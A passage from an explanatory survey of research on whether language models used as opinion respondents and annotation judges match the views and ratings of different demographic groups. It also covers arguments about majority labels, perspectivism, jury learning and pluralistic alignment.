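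Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' opinions and their post-training data, which suggests that a model's leanings come mainly from pretraining. Earlier researchers who used opinion polls had attributed more of these leanings to post-training.

### The first large comparison with opinion polls

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete, and used the similarity score s to compare the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States.

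None of the models matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall public than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. All nine matched people aged 65 and over, widowed people and people who often attend religious services poorly. The base models were trained without paid raters, so the poor match can't be due only to a shortage of raters from these groups, who are probably hard to recruit.

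Human feedback changed which groups OpenAI's models matched best. The base model davinci matched people with incomes below $30,000 (0.801) more closely than people with incomes of $100,000 or more (0.777). text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, matched the higher-income group (0.708) more closely than the lower-income group (0.692). The base model was about equally close to very conservative people (0.772) and very liberal people (0.768), but text-davinci-003 was closer to very liberal people (0.711) than to very conservative people (0.661).

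OpenAI's later models best matched the views of liberal, well-educated, well-off and less religious people, groups that closely resembled InstructGPT's raters. Santurkar and colleagues cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the resemblance, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's model trained with human feedback kept roughly the same leanings as the company's base models, so feedback training doesn't have to cause this shift, and the result probably depends on how a company does it.

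The scores against all income and political groups also fell after OpenAI's training, partly because text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer to most questions. Real groups are never that unanimous, so a model like this scores badly against any group, even one whose most common answer it gives. For example, it expressed near-total approval of Joe Biden, which exaggerated even Democrats' views. Its answers weren't consistently liberal, and on religion they were closest to those of conservatives.

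### Opinions across countries and languages

"The general population" can mean the people of one country or of the whole world, and a model may match one much better than the other. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. Each model answered each of 47 questions about values and opinions 20 times in English, and the researchers kept its most common answer to each question.

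They scored how closely each model agreed with each person. For each question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. They then averaged these values over the questions that all ten models had answered. The models' average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. These averages are a poor way to rank the models, because the highest belonged to Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to pick the middle of the scale, and that is never very far from anyone's answer. The differences between groups of people are more informative, and most of them were similar across the models.

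Swedes had the highest average score and Bulgarians the lowest, a gap of 0.090. On a question with five options, that is a little under half a step. The widest gap between social groups was 0.051, with Protestants at one end and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians at the other. People who said they lived comfortably on their income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest to manage. Scores also rose with education and were lower for people who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority. Women scored only 0.0095 higher than men.

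The gaps between countries barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had nearly the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits. The gaps therefore don't only reflect differences in who lives in each country, such as richer countries having more educated people. A person's country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Country and all 15 social traits together explained between 28% and 43%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained.

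The results also depend on which questions are asked. On 21 questions about personal values, country explained much less of the variation in agreement for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models than across the full set. Several of the other questions concern gender equality and same-sex couples, and most models either refuse to answer those or favour equal rights. The gaps for religion, and perhaps the small one for gender, may come largely from these questions.

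Some results don't fit the idea that the models mainly reflect the most active internet users. People who spent the most time online matched the models better than average, but so did people who spent the least. People who lived on farms or in the open countryside matched them better than people in big cities did. The evidence that the models lean towards richer and more educated people is stronger than the evidence that heavy internet use causes this lean.

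The pattern looks much the same across countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation that compared five GPT models' answers with nationally representative surveys. All five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. A judge with these leanings might be acceptable for a company with mostly Swedish users but unsuitable for one with mostly Bulgarian or Nigerian users.

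Even a single model may have more than one default. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that where models place the politically neutral position on 14 topics depends on the language of the prompt. The languages formed visible clusters, but the match between those clusters and the "civilizations" into which the political scientist Samuel Huntington divided the world could have been due to chance. So a default judge may apply different standards to the same comment in two languages, and nobody can yet predict the difference from the speakers' cultures.

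### Do judges sit closer to some raters?

Opinion surveys are indirect evidence of how a model judges. A model that gives liberal answers about abortion may still rate the politeness of an email as most people would. To find out whether a judge agrees with some groups more than others, researchers have to compare its ratings with those of people from different groups who rated the same texts.

Schäfer and colleagues, in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, measured how far GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were from each individual rater's on a five-point scale, using the Reddit comments and workplace emails in POPQUORN. They then estimated how that distance varied with the rater's age, gender, race, occupation and education. They analyzed these traits together because a gap between Black and White raters could otherwise come from a difference in age or education.

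Both models' ratings were further from those of Black raters than from those of White raters, by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. On offensiveness, the distance also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of a rater's age, so a 40-year age difference adds about 0.4 points, twice the gap for race. On politeness, both models were 0.34 to 0.57 points closer to raters with more schooling than to those who had not finished high school. But only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings came from people without a high school diploma, so that result could depend on a few raters. Gender and occupation had no significant effect.

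Schäfer and colleagues call the effects small compared with the full scale, and demographics explained little of the overall distance between the models and the raters. In their results, the models also don't clearly resemble one type of person.

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on the same comments and emails. Their prompt asked how "a person" would rate each text, which invited the model to estimate a typical rating more than to give its own. They compared the model's answer with each group's average rating for that text. The table shows how much further each model was from Black raters than from White raters in the two studies.

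| Model | Study | Offensiveness gap | Politeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Schäfer and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Schäfer and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 | Sun and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sun and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | Sun and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| FLAN-UL2 | Sun and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sun and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.19 |
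| Mistral 7B | Sun and colleagues | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sun and colleagues | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Tulu 2 13B | Sun and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Sun and colleagues | −0.07 | 0.22 |

On politeness, all nine models that Sun and colleagues tested were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. On offensiveness, six were significantly closer to White raters than to Black raters, two showed no significant gap, and the smaller Tulu model was closer to Black raters. Seven were significantly closer to White raters than to Asian raters. In total, 31 of the 36 comparisons favoured White raters. Gender gaps were at most 0.07 points, and the significant ones all favoured women.

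### Why a small panel can look further away

Some of these gaps could arise even if the groups agreed completely, because POPQUORN has many more White raters than Black or Asian ones. Suppose that half of the people in every group would rate a comment 1 and the other half would rate it 3. Each group's true average is 2, so a judge that answers 2 is right for all of them. If only one Black person rated the comment, the group's recorded average would be 1 or 3, and the judge would appear to be off by one point. If six White people rated it, their average would usually be near 2, and the judge's expected error would be about 0.3 points. The judge would then appear to be about 0.7 points closer to White raters only because more of them rated the comment.

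Sun and colleagues' data have this problem. Only 1,003 of the 1,500 comments had a Black rater, and only 708 had an Asian rater. The Black raters' averages varied much more from comment to comment than the White raters' (standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.79), as one would expect from averages over very few people.

Schäfer and colleagues avoided the effect of panel size by comparing the model with one rater at a time. They still found a gap for Black raters, and its size was similar for GPT-4-class models. But they found no significant gap for Asian raters on either task. Their sample had few Asian raters, so they could have missed a small gap, but much of the Asian gap in Sun and colleagues' results may be due to panel size.

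Part of the gap for Black raters reflects a real difference of opinion. In the full data, Black raters gave the comments an average offensiveness score of 2.10, compared with 1.87 from White raters.

### Twenty-three judges on three tasks

Occhipinti and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons and designed checks for the problem of panel size. They tested 23 open-weight models from five families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, eleven were instruction-tuned versions of those, and one was available only in instruction-tuned form. The tasks were POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings and a third set in which people rated how intimate a tweet is. Altogether, 971 people had given 43,402 ratings to 7,210 texts, about six per text.

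The researchers left out groups with too few raters, including Hispanic and non-binary people and those who hadn't finished high school. That left two genders, three racial groups, three levels of education and eight age brackets. Each model rated every text as a default judge, and the researchers calculated the similarity score s between its answer distribution and each group's ratings.

Race made the largest difference. The base models' average s was 0.089 higher with White raters than with Black raters, and the instruction-tuned models' was 0.047 higher. On a five-point scale, s equals 1 minus a quarter of the earth mover's distance, so a gap of 0.089 in s is a gap of 0.356 in distance (4 × 0.089). This equals moving more than a third of the judge's probability one step further from Black raters' answers, for example from "3" to "4" when they had mostly chosen "3". For the instruction-tuned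 models, the equivalent is just under a fifth (4 × 0.047 = 0.188).

With the three tasks combined, every model was closest to college-educated raters. The gaps between men and women averaged less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, who were in their sixties, while most of the instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest, aged 18 to 24.

The combined results hide some large differences between tasks. On politeness, all 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to college-educated raters. On intimacy, they were evenly divided, and on offensiveness, nine of the 12 were closest to raters with a high school education or less. So the "college-educated default" doesn't hold for offensiveness, the task that most resembles content moderation. The models' average gap between White and Black raters was also smallest on that task, at 0.023, and three of the 12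 were not closer to White raters. On politeness, six of the 12 were closest to Asian raters.

### The checks on panel size and vague answers

Panel size also affects the similarity score, especially for base models, because their probabilities are more evenly spread. Suppose a judge puts 20% on every option for the same comment, which half of each group would rate 1 and half would rate 3. The judge scores 0.75 against a large panel. Against a single rater, it scores 0.5 if that person chose 1 and 0.7 if they chose 3, for an average of 0.6. The groups again agree perfectly, yet the difference of 0.15 is larger than the gap that Occhipinti and colleagues measured.

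To remove this effect, Occhipinti and colleagues picked one rating at random from each group for each text, recalculated all the scores, and averaged the results of 20 such draws. The base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few changed sign. They conclude that most of the base models' gap came from the number of raters. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank but stayed positive in every model. The gap favoring college-educated raters over less educated ones reversed in only two of these models.

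For the other check, the researchers compared only the judge's most probable option with the group's most common rating. The base models' gaps largely closed again. The racial gaps remained in all 12 instruction-tuned models and were mostly larger than before. The researchers therefore trust the ranking of racial groups by how closely instruction-tuned judges match them, but don't interpret the size of the gaps.

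After the checks, most of the racial gap in base models is gone, while the gap in instruction-tuned models remains. This suggests that the lean towards White raters owes more to post-training than to web text, even though the gap before the checks was larger in base models (0.089) than in instruction-tuned ones (0.047). The switch from the oldest raters to the youngest fits the same explanation, since the raters whom companies have described were mostly young. The switch is also consistent with Schäfer and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o and Claude were further from older raters on offensiveness.

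Post-training also made the judges better overall. Before any checks, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher on average than the base models, a larger difference than the racial gap in either type. Larger instruction-tuned models also scored higher than smaller ones. A judge can therefore become more accurate for every group and still be more accurate for some than for others. Naming the group in the prompt, an obvious remedy, often made instruction-tuned judges match minority raters less well in Occhipinti and colleagues' tests.

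The three studies of judging are not fully independent, because they all use POPQUORN's ratings for offensiveness and politeness. More than 30 models have produced similar results, but against largely the same small set of Black and Asian raters, all in the United States. If those raters were unusual, all three studies would be wrong in the same direction. Only the intimacy ratings come from a separate dataset, and on those all 12 instruction-tuned models were again closer to White raters than to Black raters.

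## The case that group differences are small beside other causes of disagreement

Even when a judge model agrees more with White raters than with Black raters, most of its disagreement with both groups may have other causes. Some comments divide raters whatever their group, and two people of the same age, race and education often rate the same comment differently. Some researchers therefore argue that a rater's demographic group poorly predicts whether a judge will agree with that rater. If they are right, developers should worry less about which group's ratings a judge matches best and more about the model, the prompt and the texts that divide people.

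### How much a rater's background explains

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used regression, which predicts one quantity from others, to measure how much of the variation in human ratings depends on who the rater is. In POPQUORN, the collection of rated Reddit comments and workplace emails, the raters' demographic traits explained 2.9% of the variation in offensiveness ratings. Differences between the comments explained another 29%, which left 68% unexplained. For politeness, the raters' traits explained 1.4% and differences between the emails explained 44%.

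In regressions on ten sets of text ratings, raters' traits explained at most 10.6% of the variation. A similar regression explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, though the traits in that case included political attitudes. The low figures for text ratings support the view that group differences are small, and a judge can't match one group much better than another if both give nearly the same ratings.

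However, a trait can explain little of the variation and still matter. In the invented population from earlier sections, 30% of group A and 70% of group B find a comment offensive, so the majorities of the two groups disagree. Yet group membership accounts for only 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.38)² + 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.38)² = 0.026 of the total variance of 0.236, or 11%. The figure is low because people within each group disagree a lot and because group B is only 20% of the population.

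### Agreement with individual raters

Brown and colleagues tested whether the judges' own labels matched some groups' ratings more often than others'. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets with three prompts, which produced about 75,000 labels. Two of the datasets were POPQUORN's comments and emails. The third was a set of Wikipedia comments rated for toxicity, and the fourth was NLPositionality, a set of 299 social media posts that volunteers from many countries had rated for toxicity. The researchers checked whether each label was identical to each individual rating of the same text.

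They analyzed the results with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether the judge and the rater gave the same label. The predictors were the rater's gender, race and education, the prompt, and how much the people who rated the text disagreed with one another. The regression estimates the effect of each predictor while holding the others fixed. To measure disagreement, the researchers used label entropy:

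H = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

Here p(x) is the share of raters who gave label x, and n is the number of labels. H is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out.

Which group the judges agreed with more changed from dataset to dataset. They tended to agree more with White raters on both POPQUORN tasks but more with non-White raters on NLPositionality. They agreed more with men on the Wikipedia comments but less with men on NLPositionality. They agreed more with college-educated raters on politeness but less on offensiveness. Within each dataset, the three models mostly agreed more with the same groups, so Brown and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the datasets and their raters more than from the models.

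*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports more stable results for people in different parts of the world. The groups closest to the models differed between models on one dataset, but on three other datasets the models were consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa.

Brown and colleagues express the size of each gap as a probability, and all fell between 0.46 and 0.55. A value of 0.5 appears to mean no leaning, so these are not the judges' actual rates of agreement. A value of 0.55 means the odds of agreeing with one group are 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 times the odds of agreeing with the other. With that ratio, a judge that agrees with 60% of one group's ratings would agree with about 65% of the other's.

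Label entropy was by far the best predictor of agreement, but this is partly arithmetic. A judge can match all eight raters when they give the same answer, but only four when they split evenly between two answers. Entropy would therefore be a strong predictor even for a judge that heavily favoured one group. The narrow range of the gaps is better evidence that group differences are small, and that range hardly changed when the researchers left entropy out of the regression.

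### Difficult texts and sensitive raters

A confounder is a third factor that can create or hide a link between two others. Suppose Black raters happen to receive more of the difficult comments, meaning those that divide people. A judge model will agree with them less often even if it has no racial bias, because it agrees less with everyone on those comments. Difficulty is the confounder, and comparing raters on equally difficult comments removes its effect.

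Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) tested three possible confounders in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*. They used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges and about 220,000 ratings from five datasets of offensive or hateful language. The first was a text's difficulty, measured by how evenly its ratings spread across the scale. The second was a rater's sensitivity, measured by where their rating ranked among all ratings of the same text, with the most offensive rating ranked highest. The third was a rater's agreement with their own gender or ethnic group, measured by how close they came to the group's average.

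The researchers ran one logistic regression with only the dataset and the rater's gender and ethnicity, and another that added the three confounders and the text's offensiveness label. Pseudo-R², a measure of fit, rose from 0.015 to 0.213. About 60% of the judges' labels matched the rater's exactly, so the table converts the coefficients into agreement rates from a baseline of 60%. For difficulty, sensitivity and agreement, it shows the effect of a large increase of two standard deviations.

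| Change | Coefficient | Agreement, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| More difficult text | −1.747 | 21% |
| More sensitive rater | 0.499 | 71% |
| Rater closer to own ethnic group's average | 0.251 | 66% |
| Rater closer to own gender's average | 0.208 | 65% |
| Asian rater instead of White | −0.127 | 57% |
| Black rater instead of White | −0.118 | 57% |
| Hispanic rater instead of White | −0.045 (not significant) | 59% |
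| Woman instead of man | −0.036 | 59% |

The effect of difficulty is more than ten times the gap between Black and White raters. But adding the confounders widened that gap, moving the coefficient for Black raters from −0.071 to −0.118.

Some of that growth may come from how the researchers defined agreement. If only one Black person rated a text, that person's rating is also the average for Black raters, so the two match perfectly. The regression then predicts that the judge will match this rater unusually often, which makes an ordinary match rate look like a shortfall.

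Sensitivity may also be one of the ways in which race affects agreement, rather than purely a confounder, because Black raters gave POPQUORN's comments higher offensiveness scores on average. Controlling for sensitivity compares Black and White raters who are equally sensitive. A developer who wants to know how well a judge matches Black readers in general needs the comparison without that adjustment.

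Alipour and colleagues also compared each judge's labels with every group's average ratings. Only the difference between Black and White raters held in all five datasets, and the judges' labels were always closer to White raters' averages. On POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.67 with White raters and 0.42 with Black raters. On a hate speech dataset with 7,725 raters, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.42. POPQUORN probably exaggerates the gap because it had more White than Black raters per comment.

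### Why studies of the same ratings disagree

Five studies have compared judges with raters on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, and most of them also used other tasks or datasets.

| Study | Judge compared with | Racial groups | Overall result for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Each rater's label, exact match | White and non-White | Favoured group varies by dataset |
| Alipour and colleagues | Each rater's label (exact match) and each group's average | Separate | Closer to White than Black raters |
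| Schäfer and colleagues | Each rater's label, by distance | Separate | Closer to White than Black raters |
| Sun and colleagues | Each group's average | Separate | Usually closer to White than Black or Asian raters |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Each group's answer distribution | Separate | Closer to White than Black raters; Asian raters vary by task |

The age of the models explains little of the conflict, since Brown and colleagues and Alipour and colleagues both tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also both used NLPositionality and POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. Newer models show group differences too. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models passed with all raters combined but failed with Latino raters when judges had to pass in every group separately.

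Controlling for difficulty doesn't explain the conflict either. A text's difficulty is the same for everyone who rates it, so difficulty can distort a comparison between groups only if the groups rated different texts. Brown and colleagues found much the same group differences with and without the control.

How raters are grouped matters much more. Occhipinti and colleagues put politeness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that Black raters averaged 0.028 above the overall mean, Asian raters 0.027 below it, and White raters 0.001 below it. If the Black and Asian groups are the same size, merging them gives an average only 0.0005 above the mean, which nearly erases the difference between non-White and White raters.

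Merging groups can hide a judge's leaning in the same way. The judges in that study gave emails an average politeness rating of 0.38, compared with a human average of 0.58. Their average was about 0.17 below that of Asian raters, 0.20 below that of White raters and 0.23 below that of Black raters. If Black and Asian raters were merged in equal numbers, the judges would be 0.20 below the merged group, the same gap as for White raters. If one of the merged groups were larger, the differences would cancel only partly.

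Pei and Jurgens estimated that Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher for offensiveness than Asian raters did on a five-point scale, White raters 0.10 points lower, and Hispanic raters 0.41 points lower. A "non-White" category therefore combines the groups with the highest and lowest scores.

Merging racial groups probably also explains part of the conflict between results on NLPositionality. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini agreed more with non-White raters than with White raters. Alipour and colleagues found that the same model's correlation was 0.66 with White raters, 0.65 with Asian raters, 0.59 with Hispanic raters and 0.41 with Black raters. The samples also differed. Alipour and colleagues used 412 raters, about 62% of them White, while Brown and colleagues had 1,062 raters with a recorded race, 28% of them White. Brown and colleagues' non-White group probably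 includes several hundred people outside the four groups that Alipour and colleagues compared.

Counting only exact matches can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a judge rates a comment 3 out of 5. Half of the White raters choose 3 and the other half choose 2, while half of the Black raters choose 3 and the other half choose 5. The judge matches half of each group, so an exact-match test shows no gap. But the judge's rating is on average 0.5 points away from White raters' ratings and 1 point away from Black raters' ratings. The similarity score s, which compares answer distributions, would be 0.875 for White raters and 0.75 for Black raters.

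The groups themselves may also differ more on some tasks than on others. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographic traits were weak predictors of chatbot safety ratings, while race had a strong effect on politeness ratings. The same judge could therefore treat groups almost equally on one task and very differently on another.

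### Many ratings from few people

Each of POPQUORN's 262 offensiveness raters rated about 50 comments. Some people rate everything harshly, so 50 ratings from one person reveal less about a group than one rating from each of 50 people. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reran Pei and Jurgens's regression with an extra term for each rater's personal baseline. The estimated difference between Black and Asian raters barely changed (from 0.183 to 0.187 points), but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160. None of the demographic differences in the original analysis remained significant.

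The groups may still differ, because this regression compares each racial group only with Asian raters, of whom there were about 19. The same estimates put Black raters 0.29 points above White raters (0.187 + 0.099), a difference that Maurer and colleagues did not test directly. Their reported standard errors imply that raters' personal baselines have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. With roughly 32 Black and 190 White raters, the standard error of the Black–White difference should be 0.55 × √(1/32 + 1/190) ≈ 0.11. By this rough calculation, the difference would be statistically significant, but its true size could be from about 0.1 to 0.5 points.

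The same problem affects comparisons between judges and groups. The regressions in Brown et al. and Alipour et al. have no term for each rater's baseline, so they probably overstate how certain the group differences are.

### Statistical significance and practical size

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. With enough ratings, even a tiny difference can be significant. In the regression by Alipour and colleagues, the gap between men and women was highly significant but was only about one percentage point of agreement. In Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis, the difference of 0.187 points between Black and Asian raters was not significant, but it is much too large to ignore if it is real.

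Whether a gap matters in practice depends on how people use the judge. Suppose a judge agrees with 60% of White readers' ratings and 57% of Black readers' ratings. If a researcher uses it to label 500 comments, the gap amounts to 15 comments, and the standard error of an agreement rate measured on 500 comments is almost as large (about 2.2 percentage points, or 11 comments). If a company uses it to label ten million comments, a typical Black reader will disagree with about 300,000 more of its labels than a typical White reader. A single judge also repeats the same leaning on every comment, whereas the different leanings in a large pool of human raters partly cancel out.

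The average gap between groups can also be small when the gap on certain texts is large. A gap of 3 percentage points could mean no gap on 90% of comments and a gap of 30 points on the other 10%. Maurer and colleagues found some evidence of such patterns in human ratings. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words raised older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's, even though age had no reliable effect by itself. But such patterns are hard to establish. When the researchers split the raters of another dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

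Small gaps matter most when the groups are the subject of the research. A sociologist who uses a judge to study which posts Black and White readers find offensive could correct the judge's average error and still get the difference between the groups wrong. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends spending a limited budget for human ratings on the groups and texts where the judge makes the largest errors.

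### What both sides can accept

Both sides can accept that demographic groups explain only a small part of the disagreement between judges and individual raters. Both can also accept that judges match White raters better than Black raters on offensive language, since Alipour and colleagues found that gap in all five datasets. The evidence on gender and education is too inconsistent to support a general claim about which groups judges match better.

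The size of the gap between Black and White raters remains uncertain. Collecting more ratings from the same people would do little to reduce that uncertainty, because some people tend to rate higher or lower than others overall. Halving the standard error of POPQUORN's estimate of the gap would take about four times as many people in each group, or roughly 130 Black and 760 White raters.

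## The case that matching the majority is the wrong goal

Researchers who argue over which groups a judge model matches best mostly agree that a judge should match people's answers. Others question that goal, and their objections would apply even to a judge that matched the majority perfectly. Some say that using the majority's answer ignores what a minority knows or suffers. Some say that a single verdict can't represent a divided public, and others that predicting people's answers is different from representing those people.

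### Disagreement as information

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between raters is often information worth keeping. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), an early statement of this view, recommends keeping the different labels instead of settling on one by majority vote. Standard labelling assumes that there is one true answer, so if raters disagree, some of them must be wrong, and taking the majority answer is meant to remove their errors.

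Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, attribute part of the standard approach to a confusion between two meanings of "bias". A rater whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, and developers easily conclude that the rater is prejudiced or careless. But the rater may know more than the others. Suppose ten people rate a message, and only one recognises a phrase in it as a threat, because strangers have sent it to her before. Her label is the only informed one, but a majority vote discards it as an outlier. Fleisig and colleagues count such experience as a form of expertise. They add that a model's decisions affect some people more than others, which an equal vote does not account for.

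Some disagreement between raters isn't worth keeping. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates resolvable disagreement, which a better task design would reduce, from irreducible disagreement, which comes from who the raters are. Clearer instructions can settle whether a painting of a bird counts as a "bird", but they may not settle whether a joke about immigrants is offensive. Perspectivists also need a way to tell a dissenting rater from a careless one without using disagreement as the test. They could include a few texts on which no reasonable person could disagree, or check whether a rater gives the same text the same label twice.

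Forcing raters to choose one answer can also hide what they think. Guerdan and colleagues point out that many rating tasks require a yes or no even from people who consider both answers reasonable. In the invented population from earlier sections, 38% of people call a comment offensive. Suppose another 15% would accept either label but pick "not offensive" when they have to choose. Then 53% accept "offensive" and at least 62% accept "not offensive", so each label is acceptable to a majority.

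One objection to perspectivism is that some questions, such as whether a dose of a drug is safe, have correct answers that a vote can't settle. Fleisig and colleagues agree that people without medical training shouldn't label medical text. They describe a range of practices from "democratic", where everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven", and ask developers to be open about where in that range they choose to work. The objection limits where perspectivism applies, but it doesn't justify using the majority answer, which is no more reliable as a guide to safe doses.

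### Choosing whose labels count

Many AI judges have to give one verdict, because a platform either removes a comment or leaves it up. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) accept this and ask whose labels should decide the verdict. With a majority vote, it depends on who happened to label the data. In the dataset of toxic comments the researchers used, 74% of the labelers were White.

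One model, trained on 107,620 social media comments each rated by five people, predicts how each of 17,280 raters would rate a new comment. A developer chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of the averages as its verdict, so one unusual jury has little influence. The developer can also see how many of the juries would have decided differently.

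A jury model, which predicts each rater's label individually, was more accurate than a standard classifier for the raters whom the classifier predicted worst. The classifier gave each comment one rating, which missed Black raters' labels by an average of 1.12 points on a five-point scale and Asian raters' labels by 0.83. The jury model's average errors were 0.65 for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters.

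Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 whose designs they could analyze gave non-White raters 2.9 times their share in the original data. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, which tended to be ones that divided raters. Some of these verdicts probably changed because of better predictions rather than the new juries, since the jury model was also more accurate than the classifier when both predicted the average rating of the same ten people (errors of 0.27 and 0.41).

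An explicit choice of jury can still be a bad one. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could leave out a relevant group or put racists on the jury, and that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions. They want companies to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can object to it. Few people can raise that objection to a majority vote among raters they know nothing about.

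### What a single verdict can express

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can reflect a divided public. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

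A judge that returns one verdict can't be Overton-pluralistic on a contested comment, because "offensive" and "not offensive" are both reasonable and it can return only one. Sorensen and colleagues say this kind of pluralism needs longer answers. It suits advice better than labels. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to write pluralistic answers. A judge could come close if its instructions let it select every label it rates as reasonable.

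A judge can satisfy steerable pluralism and still return a single verdict. In the invented population, it should return "offensive" when asked to answer for group B, where 70% find the comment offensive, and "not offensive" for group A, where 30% do. But someone has to choose the group, and the verdict doesn't reflect the views of the 30% of group B who disagree with their majority. This approach also works only if the judge can answer accurately for a named group.

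A judge with distributional pluralism matches the population's range of views only across many verdicts, so it could give two identical comments different verdicts. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also note that a proportional model will express harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. A judge can avoid the randomness by reporting the percentage of people who would object to a comment, but then someone has to decide how high that percentage must be before the platform acts.

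They define an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. The two tests conflict when a misconception is widespread, and a judge of factual accuracy should then follow the evidence.

### Three rules for the same comment

Suppose the comment is about group B, which makes up 20% of the invented population. A platform could reasonably follow the majority, answer in proportion to the public's views, or protect the group most affected. The table shows the verdicts under each rule for 1,000 comments that all divide people the same way, and how often those verdicts agree with a randomly chosen person.

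| Rule | Comments labelled offensive | Agreement, everyone | Agreement, group A | Agreement, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0 | 62% | 70% | 30% |
| Answer in proportion | about 380 | 53% | 55% | 45% |
| Follow the most affected group | 1,000 | 38% | 30% | 70% |

Even if an AI judge predicted all these percentages exactly, its predictions would not determine which rule the platform should use. That depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does and whom it harms.

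Out of 100 people, 24 members of group A and 14 members of group B find the comment offensive, and the other 62 don't. If leaving it up harms each of the 38 as much as removing it harms each of the 62, following the majority does the least harm. Now suppose that leaving it up harms each offended member of group B w times as much, because the comment is about them. The total harm from leaving it up is then 24 + 14w, compared with 62 from removing it, so removal does less harm when w is greater than 38/14, or about 2.7. People may therefore agree on every fact about public opinion and still disagree about whether to remove the comment, only because they disagree about w.

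Reserving seats for the affected group is a milder form of protection, and it may not change the verdict. If each member of group A has a 0.3 chance of voting "offensive" and each member of group B has a 0.7 chance, a twelve-person jury with ten members from A and two from B produces an average of 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4 "offensive" votes. In an example by Gordon and colleagues, a platform gives four seats to the group that a news story concerns. Four seats for group B would raise the average only to 5.2 votes, still less than half. Group B needs seven seats before the average exceeds six.

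A platform can get similar results by changing its cutoff. Following the majority means acting when more than 50% of people find a comment offensive. With a cutoff of 35%, the platform would remove this comment. Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff "a policy determination". But a lower cutoff protects every minority that objects to something, including a minority that objects to harmless comments about group B. The rule that protects the most affected group avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which group that is.

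### Do judges measure human judgment at all?

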